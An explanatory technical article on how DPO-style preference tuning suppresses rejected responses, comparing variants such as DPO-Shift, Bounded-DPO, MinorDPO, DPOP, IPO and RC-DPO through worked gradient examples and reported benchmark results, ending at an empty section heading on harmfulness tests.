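# Does weaker suppression of rejected responses make preference-tuned language models more harmful?

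## How preference tuning pushes rejected responses down

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. By then, the model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and developers have usually also trained it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In preference tuning, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the picked answer more probable relative to the other. Developers use this stage to make assistants more helpful and to get them to decline dangerous requests.

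Preference tuning trains a model to favor one response over another, usually by making the rejected response less probable. Researchers disagree about how strongly to suppress it. The standard method does so strongly enough that the preferred response often becomes less probable too, and several newer methods use weaker suppression to prevent this. Whether weaker suppression makes a model more likely to give harmful responses depends considerably on how the training updates are calculated.

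### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products get extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms and add the tokens' log probabilities instead.

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ that the annotator preferred, and a rejected response $y_r$. The word "rejected" can mislead, because the annotator may have found nothing wrong with $y_r$ and only liked $y_c$ more.

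The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to predict how highly people would rate a response. It then trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant of it.

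DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken just after supervised fine-tuning. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, so that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Mathematicians have long known the best possible solution to this kind of problem:

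$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: it is $\beta$ times the log-probability that the response has gained over the reference model, plus a leftover term, $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It puts the chance that someone prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Only probabilities that a computer can easily look up remain. Write

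$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

for the reward margin, which is how much more the chosen response has gained in log-probability over the reference model than the rejected one has. (Many papers multiply this by $\beta$ before they call it a margin.) The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m).$$

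Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so $m = 0$ and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693.

### One term up, one term down

To see what a training step does, differentiate the loss with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model never changes, so its terms drop out of the derivative of $m$. Write $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response. The chain rule then gives

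$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_c - \nabla_\theta\,\ell_r\big].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes the probability of the rejected response down. Both have the same coefficient. "Suppression strength" refers to how hard the second term pushes, and methods that weaken it mostly shrink or cap that term and leave the first unchanged.

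The shared coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ is largest when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and it weakens the update as the reward margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without this coefficient. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model produced long runs of the word "when", which they attributed to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood.

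The coefficient shrinks slowly, though. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, it falls to half its starting value only when $\beta m$ reaches $\log 3$. This requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to shift by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Until then, DPO keeps pushing down a rejected response that the model is already very unlikely to produce.

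*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of preferred responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, and follows each through training. The lowering part had no clear effect on examples like those in the training data, but late in training it affected behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The paper suggests that this part may help DPO generalise better than plain imitation. If so, a method that weakens it could generalise worse, and results on the training examples would not show the difference.

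### A worked example

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a prompt where the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but these numbers are easy to follow. This example uses $\beta = 0.1$.

This time, differentiate with respect to the two probabilities themselves. Since the derivative of $\log\pi$ is $1/\pi$,

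$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}.$$

At the start $m = 0$ and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The sensitivity to the chosen probability is therefore $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.125$ in size, and the sensitivity to the rejected probability is $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.5$. The loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response. Everything except the two denominators cancels when one divides one expression by the other, so the ratio is simply the chosen probability over the rejected one, a result that *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives. Holding the chosen response at 0.4 and letting the rejected one fall gives this:

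| Rejected probability | Loss | Sensitivity to chosen | Sensitivity to rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.659 | 0.121 | 0.97 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.111 | 4.43 | 40 |

As the rejected response becomes less probable, the loss depends more steeply on its probability. Cho and colleagues conclude that the rejected response can come to dominate training.

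However, the size of the imbalance depends on the units. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, also argue that DPO lowers the rejected response faster than it raises the chosen one, but they measure each probability as a multiple of its reference value. In those units, the ratio in the example starts at 1 and reaches only 2 in the second row. In log-probabilities, the units of the gradient formula above, the two pushes are equal throughout. These measures all express the same derivative in different units. If the reference model had given 0.1 to the chosen response and 0.4 to the rejected one, the imbalance in raw probabilities would have started in the opposite direction.

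A response's probability also doesn't necessarily change faster when the loss is more sensitive to it. Suppose the model were only a table with one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. A small DPO step would raise the chosen response's score by some amount $\delta$ and lower the rejected response's score by the same amount. With the probabilities in the example, the chosen response's probability would rise by about $0.28\,\delta$ and the rejected response's would fall by about $0.13\,\delta$. The chosen probability would therefore change about twice as much, even though the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected one. Training this table on a single pair could never lower the chosen response's probability.

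Real models do lower it, and often. The 4:1 figure cannot explain that by itself.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The loss depends on the two probabilities only through $m$, so any two outcomes with the same reward margin have the same loss. In the example, training could end with a chosen probability of 0.8 and a rejected probability of 0.04. The chosen probability has then doubled and the rejected one has dropped to two fifths of its starting value, so $m = \log 5$. Training could also end with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01. The chosen probability has then halved and the rejected one has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, so $m$ is again $\log 5$. Both outcomes lower the loss from 0.693 to about 0.616.

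The two outcomes differ greatly in the total probability of all other possible responses to the prompt. That total starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.16 in the first outcome and 0.79 in the second. The preference pair contains no information about those other responses, so its loss doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name "likelihood displacement" to the second kind of outcome, in which the chosen response becomes less probable during training although the reward margin grows. They formally define it as a decrease in both the loss over a dataset and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

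The loss allows displacement but does not require it. Displacement is common because the same weights produce every response, so a step that lowers the rejected response's probability also tends to lower the probability of similar responses. The chosen response is often very similar, since it answers the same prompt and may come from the same model. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition under which the two responses are similar enough that the update lowers the chosen one's probability too. The same paper plots a DPO run in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout.

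DPO can greatly reduce the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) used it to train Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. The chosen responses lost 11.90 log units and the rejected ones lost 26.35, so the margin between them grew by 14.45, which is what the DPO loss rewards. The output that was already most likely gained 5.85. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still treats displacement as a critical flaw of DPO-style methods and warns that it can shift probability to unsafe responses, but Lambert writes that the practical effect is not well known.

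### A recorded response and a kind of behaviour

Log-probabilities like these are easy to measure, and papers on preference tuning are full of them. They describe the likelihood of one recorded response, meaning one exact string of tokens in a dataset. Someone worried about safety wants to know how often the model gives harmful answers in any wording, which is a different quantity. For a prompt $x$ it is

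$$H(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

a sum over every harmful answer the model could write. The recorded rejected response supplies at most one term of that sum, and if it is harmless it supplies none.

Any one wording of a refusal has a tiny probability. If a refusal is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the model would produce that exact refusal only about once in five billion attempts, even if it refused every time. The recorded refusal can therefore become a thousand times less likely while the model refuses just as often with different wording.

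The chosen responses in Mouiche and Bahi's run lost 11.90 log units. If the logarithm is natural, that makes a response roughly 150,000 times less probable, but spread evenly over 100 tokens, the loss would leave each token with about 89% of its former probability. The loss is probably not spread evenly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. A drop at one word may mean only that the model now prefers a synonym, or it may mean that the model no longer begins its answer with "I can't", and the total for the response doesn't distinguish between the two.

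Pushing the probability of one recorded set of dangerous instructions to nearly zero also removes only one term from $H(x)$. Whether the thousands of paraphrases become less likely too depends on how the training generalises, and the only way to find out is to sample answers from the model and read them. Evidence that a method keeps chosen responses likely, or fails to make rejected ones unlikely, is therefore weak evidence about whether it makes a model more or less harmful. Razin and colleagues measured both response probabilities and harm in the same models, which is a large part of why their safety experiment matters to this question.

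### Datasets and measures

Three public datasets supply most of the preference pairs in the experiments. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data consist of conversations between people and an AI assistant, each ending in two possible replies. In one part, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. The other part contains deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers, and the chosen reply is the less harmful one. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness for each pair. It also has a label marking each response as safe or unsafe, so researchers can distinguish rejected responses that are dangerous from those that are only worse. UltraFeedback contains answers to general instructions, written by a range of models and rated by GPT-4. Lambert describes it as the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Its ratings cover qualities such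 as truthfulness and helpfulness but include no separate grade for harmlessness.

The harmful output rate is the share of sampled answers to a set of prompts that a human or automatic judge marks as harmful. It estimates the average of $H(x)$ over those prompts, so it depends on the choice of prompts and the strictness of the judge. The refusal rate is the share of unsafe prompts that the model declines to answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can give an evasive or useless answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Any claim that a method has made a model safer needs a check on over-refusal and general helpfulness, because a model can reach a perfect refusal rate by declining everything, or a harmful output rate of zero by only repeating "when".

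The question is whether a model trained with a weaker push on rejected responses produces harmful output more often than one trained with the standard push, other things being equal. One view is that it does, because where rejected responses are harmful, a weaker push leaves the model more likely to produce them and others like them. The opposite view is that the danger comes from strong suppression, which moves probability away from both the preferred and the rejected response and toward answers that no annotator has looked at, some of them harmful. A third view is that rejected responses often aren't harmful. Many are safe, acceptable answers that lost only because the other one was better, so leaving them more probable reduces safety little or not at all.

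## Ways of pushing rejected responses down less

Some methods weaken the push on rejected responses by multiplying it by a constant, while others let it fade or stop it once the rejected response is improbable enough. A third group supports the chosen response and leaves the push on the rejected one in place. Papers tend to present all of these as remedies for likelihood displacement, but their effects on the rejected response differ considerably.

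Two more symbols keep the formulas short. Write $a_c$ for the log-probability that the chosen response has gained over the reference model, and $a_r$ for what the rejected response has gained. Both start at zero, and a negative value means that the response has become less probable. The reward margin is $m = a_c - a_r$, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_c - a_r]\big).$$

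### Shrinking or capping the rejected term

The simplest change is to multiply the rejected term by a number. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, used a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_c - f a_r]\big).$$

With $f = 0.5$, every training step pushes the log-probability of the rejected response down half as hard as it pushes that of the chosen response up. Yang and colleagues also tried schedules in which $f$ changes linearly between a minimum and 1. *3D-Properties*, a 2024 paper on the weaknesses of DPO, gives the two terms separate weights, $\beta_+$ for the chosen response and $\beta_-$ for the rejected one. Setting $\beta_+ = \beta$ and $\beta_- = f\beta$ turns that loss into DPO-Shift.

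Cho and colleagues, whose worked example appeared above, proposed a method called Bounded-DPO. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. In the notation used here, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bounded}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_c - \log(\lambda e^{a_r} + 1 - \lambda)]\big).$$

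Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives DPO, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the rejected response from the loss. For values in between, the inner logarithm cannot fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$ however improbable the rejected response becomes, which limits how much suppressing it can lower the loss. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the push on the rejected response starts half as strong as the push on the chosen one. It becomes one eleventh as strong when the rejected response is ten times less probable than under the reference model, and about one hundredth as strong when it is a hundred times less probable.

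MinorDPO cuts the push off completely. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, limited the penalty on the rejected response, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Minor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_c - \max(0, a_r)]\big).$$

This loss includes the rejected response only while the model being trained gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. Below that level, the loss doesn't push it down directly, but its probability can still fall because probabilities sum to one and the chosen response is becoming more probable.

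### Aiming at a finite margin

DPO's loss keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so there is no margin at which the push stops. Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which has a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the target margin, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to the reference. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is $m = 5$, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one need to shift by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The push shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the target. Past the target, training reverses and makes the rejected response more probable relative to the chosen one. But DPO's coefficient is still at half its starting value after the odds have shifted by a factor of 59,000.

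IPO therefore limits how much training widens the gap, but it doesn't fix either probability, because its loss, like DPO's, depends on them only through $m$. In practice IPO doesn't seem to prevent displacement. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) plots training curves for Mistral-7B and groups IPO with DPO among the methods in which chosen and rejected responses lose probability together.

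### Supporting the chosen response instead

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, is a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues that adds a penalty whenever the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_c - a_r - \gamma\max(0, -a_c)]\big).$$

Cho and colleagues set the penalty weight $\gamma$ to 5, following the original paper. DPOP is identical to DPO as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. When it becomes less probable than that, the upward push on its probability becomes six times as strong relative to the downward push on the rejected response's probability.

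In the earlier outcome, where the chosen probability halves to 0.2 and the rejected one drops to 0.01, the DPO loss falls but the DPOP loss rises from 0.693 to 0.790, so DPOP training discourages it. However, the penalty raises the coefficient that scales both the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one, so it doesn't weaken suppression. At those probabilities, the sensitivity of the loss to the rejected probability is 5.46, compared with 4.60 under DPO. A large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can also offset the penalty, which is why Cho and colleagues argue that DPOP keeps DPO's basic weakness.

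Another common remedy, DPO+NLL, adds the loss from supervised fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x).$$

The added term contains no rejected response, so the formula for the push on that response is the same as in DPO. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and twenty times as hard at the first step. The DPO term also weakens during training, while $\alpha$ stays constant. Cho and colleagues warn that the added term can dominate the loss and move the model far from the reference. They find that when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or less, the combined loss has much the same shape as DPO's.

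### How strong the push is in numbers

The example with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 allows a direct comparison of these losses. Suppose again that $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response stays at 0.4 and the rejected one falls. Each loss's sensitivity to the rejected probability is $\beta\,\sigma(-z)/\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$ multiplied by the method's weight on the rejected term, where $z$ is the sigmoid's argument. That weight is 1 for DPO, $f$ for DPO-Shift, and the trained model's share of the mixture for Bounded-DPO.

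At a rejected probability of 0.01, DPO's sensitivity is 4.43, as before. DPO-Shift with $f = 0.5$ has a sensitivity of $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.471/0.01 = 2.36$. For Bounded-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture probability is 0.055 and the trained model contributes one eleventh of it, so the sensitivity is 0.44.

| Method | Sensitivity at 0.05 | Sensitivity at 0.01 | Push on rejected relative to chosen, at 0.01 | Fall in rejected that offsets a halved chosen |
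|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.97 | 4.43 | 100% | 2-fold |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 0.87 | 4.04 | 90% | 2.2-fold |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.49 | 2.36 | 50% | 4-fold |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 9% | only a fall to zero |
| MinorDPO | 0 | 0 | 0% | none is enough |
| DPOP, $\gamma=5$ | 0.97 | 4.43 | 100% (17% if chosen falls) | 64-fold |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$ | 0.97 | 4.43 | 4% | only a fall to zero |

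The fourth column compares the two pushes on log-probabilities, which are equal under DPO. The last column shows how far the rejected response's probability must fall to return the loss to its starting value if the chosen response has lost half its probability. Under DPO, it must also halve. Under DPOP, it must fall 64-fold, and under Bounded-DPO and DPO+NLL it would have to reach zero. The table omits IPO because its squared loss has a different scale. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's push on the rejected response's log-probability drops to 54% of its starting strength by the time that response's probability reaches 0.01, compared with 89% for DPO.

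The absolute sensitivities can mislead because the optimizer rescales gradients. Yang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both trained with versions of AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so multiplying an entire loss by ten leaves the steps almost unchanged. The strength of one push relative to the other therefore matters more than its absolute strength. DPO+NLL leaves the rejected term unchanged, but its added likelihood term accounts for most of each step, so the rejected response gets about 4% of the push that the chosen one gets.

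The rejected response can still lose nearly all its probability. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B, a very small open model, for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO+NLL moved the chosen responses toward a probability of 100% and the rejected ones toward 0%. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer has almost none left for any other, even if the loss doesn't push the others down.

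### What Bounded-DPO guarantees

Bounded-DPO comes with a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. At the start of training, the mixture equals the reference probability. If the loss never rises afterwards, the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture can't fall below its starting value:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\lambda\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} \ \ge\ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

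The denominator on the left is at least $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. Multiplying through gives

$$\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) \ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability, so its log-probability falls by at most 0.69. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90.

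The proof covers a dataset with a single pair and assumes that every step lowers the loss. Real training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, so the loss on any one pair can rise, and the bound for that pair then fails. The proof also covers only the chosen response exactly as worded in the dataset.

The same paper proves that Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. The method therefore still lowers the rejected response's probability, but it removes most of the pressure to keep lowering it once it is small. Training then has to raise the chosen response's probability to make further progress. By contrast, DPO's loss can get arbitrarily close to zero while the chosen response's probability stays at 0.1, as long as the rejected one's goes to 0.

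In the run on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. Bounded-DPO and DPOP each raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one. They also stayed closer to the reference model. After 100 passes, the KL divergence from the reference was 177 for Bounded-DPO and 240 for DPOP, compared with 347 for DPO+NLL and 372 for DPO. When Cho and colleagues asked these models to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the DPO model kept repeating "$X^2 + 3 - 3 = 12$". The Bounded-DPO model reached the correct answers, 3 and −3, after a muddled intermediate step. This was a single prompt and a deliberately extreme run, but it illustrates how a model can behave after the chosen and rejected responses have both become less likely.

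### The trade-off in DPO-Shift

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about what a smaller $f$ does in one training step. It's easiest to follow with the gradients written out. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, let $\eta$ be the step size, and let $k$ be the coefficient that multiplies both pushes. A small step changes the log-probabilities by about

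$$\Delta\ell_c = \eta k\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - f\, g_r\!\cdot g_c\big), \qquad \Delta\ell_r = \eta k\,\big(g_r\!\cdot g_c - f\,\|g_r\|^2\big).$$

The dot product $g_r\cdot g_c$ measures how far the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. When it is positive, pushing the rejected response down drags the chosen one down too. Now subtract the result for ordinary DPO, where $f = 1$. Compared with DPO, the chosen response gains an extra

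$$(1-f)\,\eta k\; g_r\!\cdot g_c,$$

and the reward margin changes by an extra

$$(1-f)\,\eta k\,\big(g_r\!\cdot g_c - \|g_r\|^2\big).$$

If $g_r\cdot g_c$ is positive but smaller than $\|g_r\|^2$, a smaller $f$ gives a higher chosen probability and a smaller margin. This is the trade-off in the theorem. (Yang and colleagues state the second half for a smoothed count of the pairs whose margin is positive, and the sign works out the same way.)

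The benefit to the chosen response depends on the dot product being positive on average. On UltraFeedback's test set, the average was clearly positive, and the dot product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. These measurements used a version of Llama 3-8B, Meta's open model, before preference tuning. For the other 28.6% or so of pairs, weaker suppression would do nothing for the chosen response or slightly hold it back. UltraFeedback has many pairs with nearly identical answers. In one example from the paper, both responses are the single word "Female". The results may be rather different for datasets that pair a refusal with detailed harmful instructions, since those answers share little wording.

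According to the main text, the quantity that governs the margin was negative for 81.7% of pairs. An appendix lists the same 81.7% as positive, apparently by mistake, because the reported average is negative. For the remaining 18% or so, $g_r\cdot g_c$ is at least as large as $\|g_r\|^2$, so a DPO step on that pair alone wouldn't lower the rejected response's probability. Reducing $f$ makes this more common, since the rejected response then becomes more probable whenever $g_r\cdot g_c$ exceeds $f\|g_r\|^2$. With a small enough $f$, preference tuning could make many rejected responses more probable than before. The paper's plots are broadly consistent with this. As $f$ decreases, the chosen and rejected responses both shift toward higher probabilities, and the model ranks fewer test pairs correctly.

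The theorem gives DPO and DPO-Shift the same coefficient $k$, which is exact only at the first step, when $a_r$ is still zero. It also treats each pair separately, although a real update combines many pairs, and each pair can change the likelihood of the others' responses.

### Why a slightly stronger push broke the model

Yang and colleagues also tried pushing rejected responses down more. They trained Llama 3-8B with $f = 1.05$, only 5% above DPO's value, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

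The loss formula suggests why such a small change mattered. Suppose training lowers both responses' log-probabilities by the same amount $s$. The expression in DPO-Shift's brackets then changes from $a_c - f a_r$ to

$$(a_c - s) - f(a_r - s) = a_c - f a_r + (f-1)s.$$

With $f = 1$, the $s$ cancels, so a shared fall doesn't change the loss. With $f = 1.05$, every shared fall lowers the loss, and because log-probabilities can decrease forever, training can keep lowering it by making both answers less likely. With $f$ below 1, a shared fall raises the loss. DPO, where $f = 1$, is therefore on the boundary between losses that reward displacement and losses that penalise it.

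This also helps explain why a tiny reduction can have a large effect. With $f = 0.95$, the sensitivity to the rejected response in the worked example is 4.23, close to DPO's 4.43. Yet Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.475 for DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ on UltraFeedback's chosen test responses, compared with 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so the tokens of chosen responses were on average about four times as probable under DPO-Shift. Most of the protection against displacement seems to come from crossing the boundary at all. If so, someone worried that weak suppression leaves harmful responses too probable could keep the chosen responses likely without giving up much suppression.

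### Results on general benchmarks

MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions on which a stronger model, here GPT-4o, scores the answers out of ten. Yang and colleagues used it to compare Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, after training each on UltraFeedback with different values of $f$:

| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 5.640 | 5.880 |
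| $f = 0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| $f = 0.6$ | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| $f = 0.7$ | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| DPO ($f = 1$) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

Halving the push clearly hurt both models, although they still did better than with no preference tuning. The evidence that a mild reduction helps is weak. Llama 3-8B gained 0.225 at $f = 0.9$ but scored 0.294 lower at $f = 0.95$ than at $f = 0.9$, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. No fixed value of $f$ beat DPO on Qwen 2-7B. The best Qwen score, 7.044, came from a schedule that raised $f$ from 0.95 to 1 during training.

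In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift with $f$ near 1 consistently beat DPO. However, the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to prefer the response closer to it in meaning, which gives an obvious advantage to a method that keeps the dataset's chosen responses probable.

Cho and colleagues tested Bounded-DPO on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The models tested on IFEval had trained on UltraFeedback, and those tested on GSM8K had trained on a reasoning dataset called UltraInteract.

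| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | – | – |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column and beat DPO at every $\lambda$ the paper tested, but the margins are small. Each configuration had one run, and the reported score is for the best combination of learning rate and training length. With 541 prompts and scores near 25%, sampling error alone is close to two percentage points. MinorDPO, which stops pushing the rejected response down once its probability falls below the reference model's, did at least as well as DPO, so strong continued suppression evidently wasn't necessary for following instructions at this scale.

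### Rescaling the gradients

RC-DPO, a 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, changes the gradients during training without changing the loss. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the method. At each step, RC-DPO estimates the size of the chosen gradient, $c$, and of the rejected gradient, $d$, on part of the model's output layer. It then multiplies the chosen gradient by $\alpha = \sqrt{d/c}$ and divides the rejected gradient by $\alpha$, so that both have size $\sqrt{cd}$. If the rejected gradient is four times as large as the chosen one, RC-DPO doubles the push on the chosen response and halves the push on the rejected one.

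The adjustment can also go the other way. When the rejected gradient is the smaller of the two, RC-DPO strengthens suppression. Cai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write code, using correct GPT-4o solutions as chosen responses and programs that failed at least one test as rejected ones. They then tracked the same 512 prompts under DPO and RC-DPO, with three different sources of rejected programs:

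| Source of rejected programs | Change in chosen, DPO | Change in chosen, RC-DPO | Change in rejected, DPO | Change in rejected, RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller 3B model | −10.2 | −5.9 | −63.5 | −54.0 |
| The original 14B model | −8.2 | −5.7 | −44.4 | −39.0 |
| The reference model itself | −6.8 | −11.7 | −16.3 | −22.5 |

When the rejected responses were programs from the 3B model or the original 14B model, RC-DPO lowered their log-probability less on average than DPO did, and the chosen responses kept more of their probability. When the rejected responses were the reference model's own failures, the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell further than under DPO. Those failures also had the weakest rejected gradients of any source Cai and colleagues measured, so RC-DPO may well have amplified the downward push on them.

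None of this changed coding ability much. With rejects from the 3B model, both DPO and RC-DPO produced a model that solved 64.34% of held-out problems on its first attempt. Compared with DPO, RC-DPO raised the rate from 61.96% to 62.52% with the original 14B model's rejects and lowered it from 63.32% to 62.16% with the reference model's own failures. DPO with 3B rejects lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 10.2 on average, yet the trained model solved more problems than the starting model (61.7%). Training can evidently improve a model's behaviour even while making the chosen responses much less likely.

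The content of the rejected responses may matter more than how strongly a method suppresses them. Cai and colleagues also used meaningless text of matching length as the rejected response. DPO suppressed this text more strongly than real rejected programs, but the 14B model averaged 60.92% over four sampled answers per problem, compared with 62.63% when it was trained with real rejected programs and 60.89% when it was trained again on only the chosen programs.

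### Tests of harmfulness

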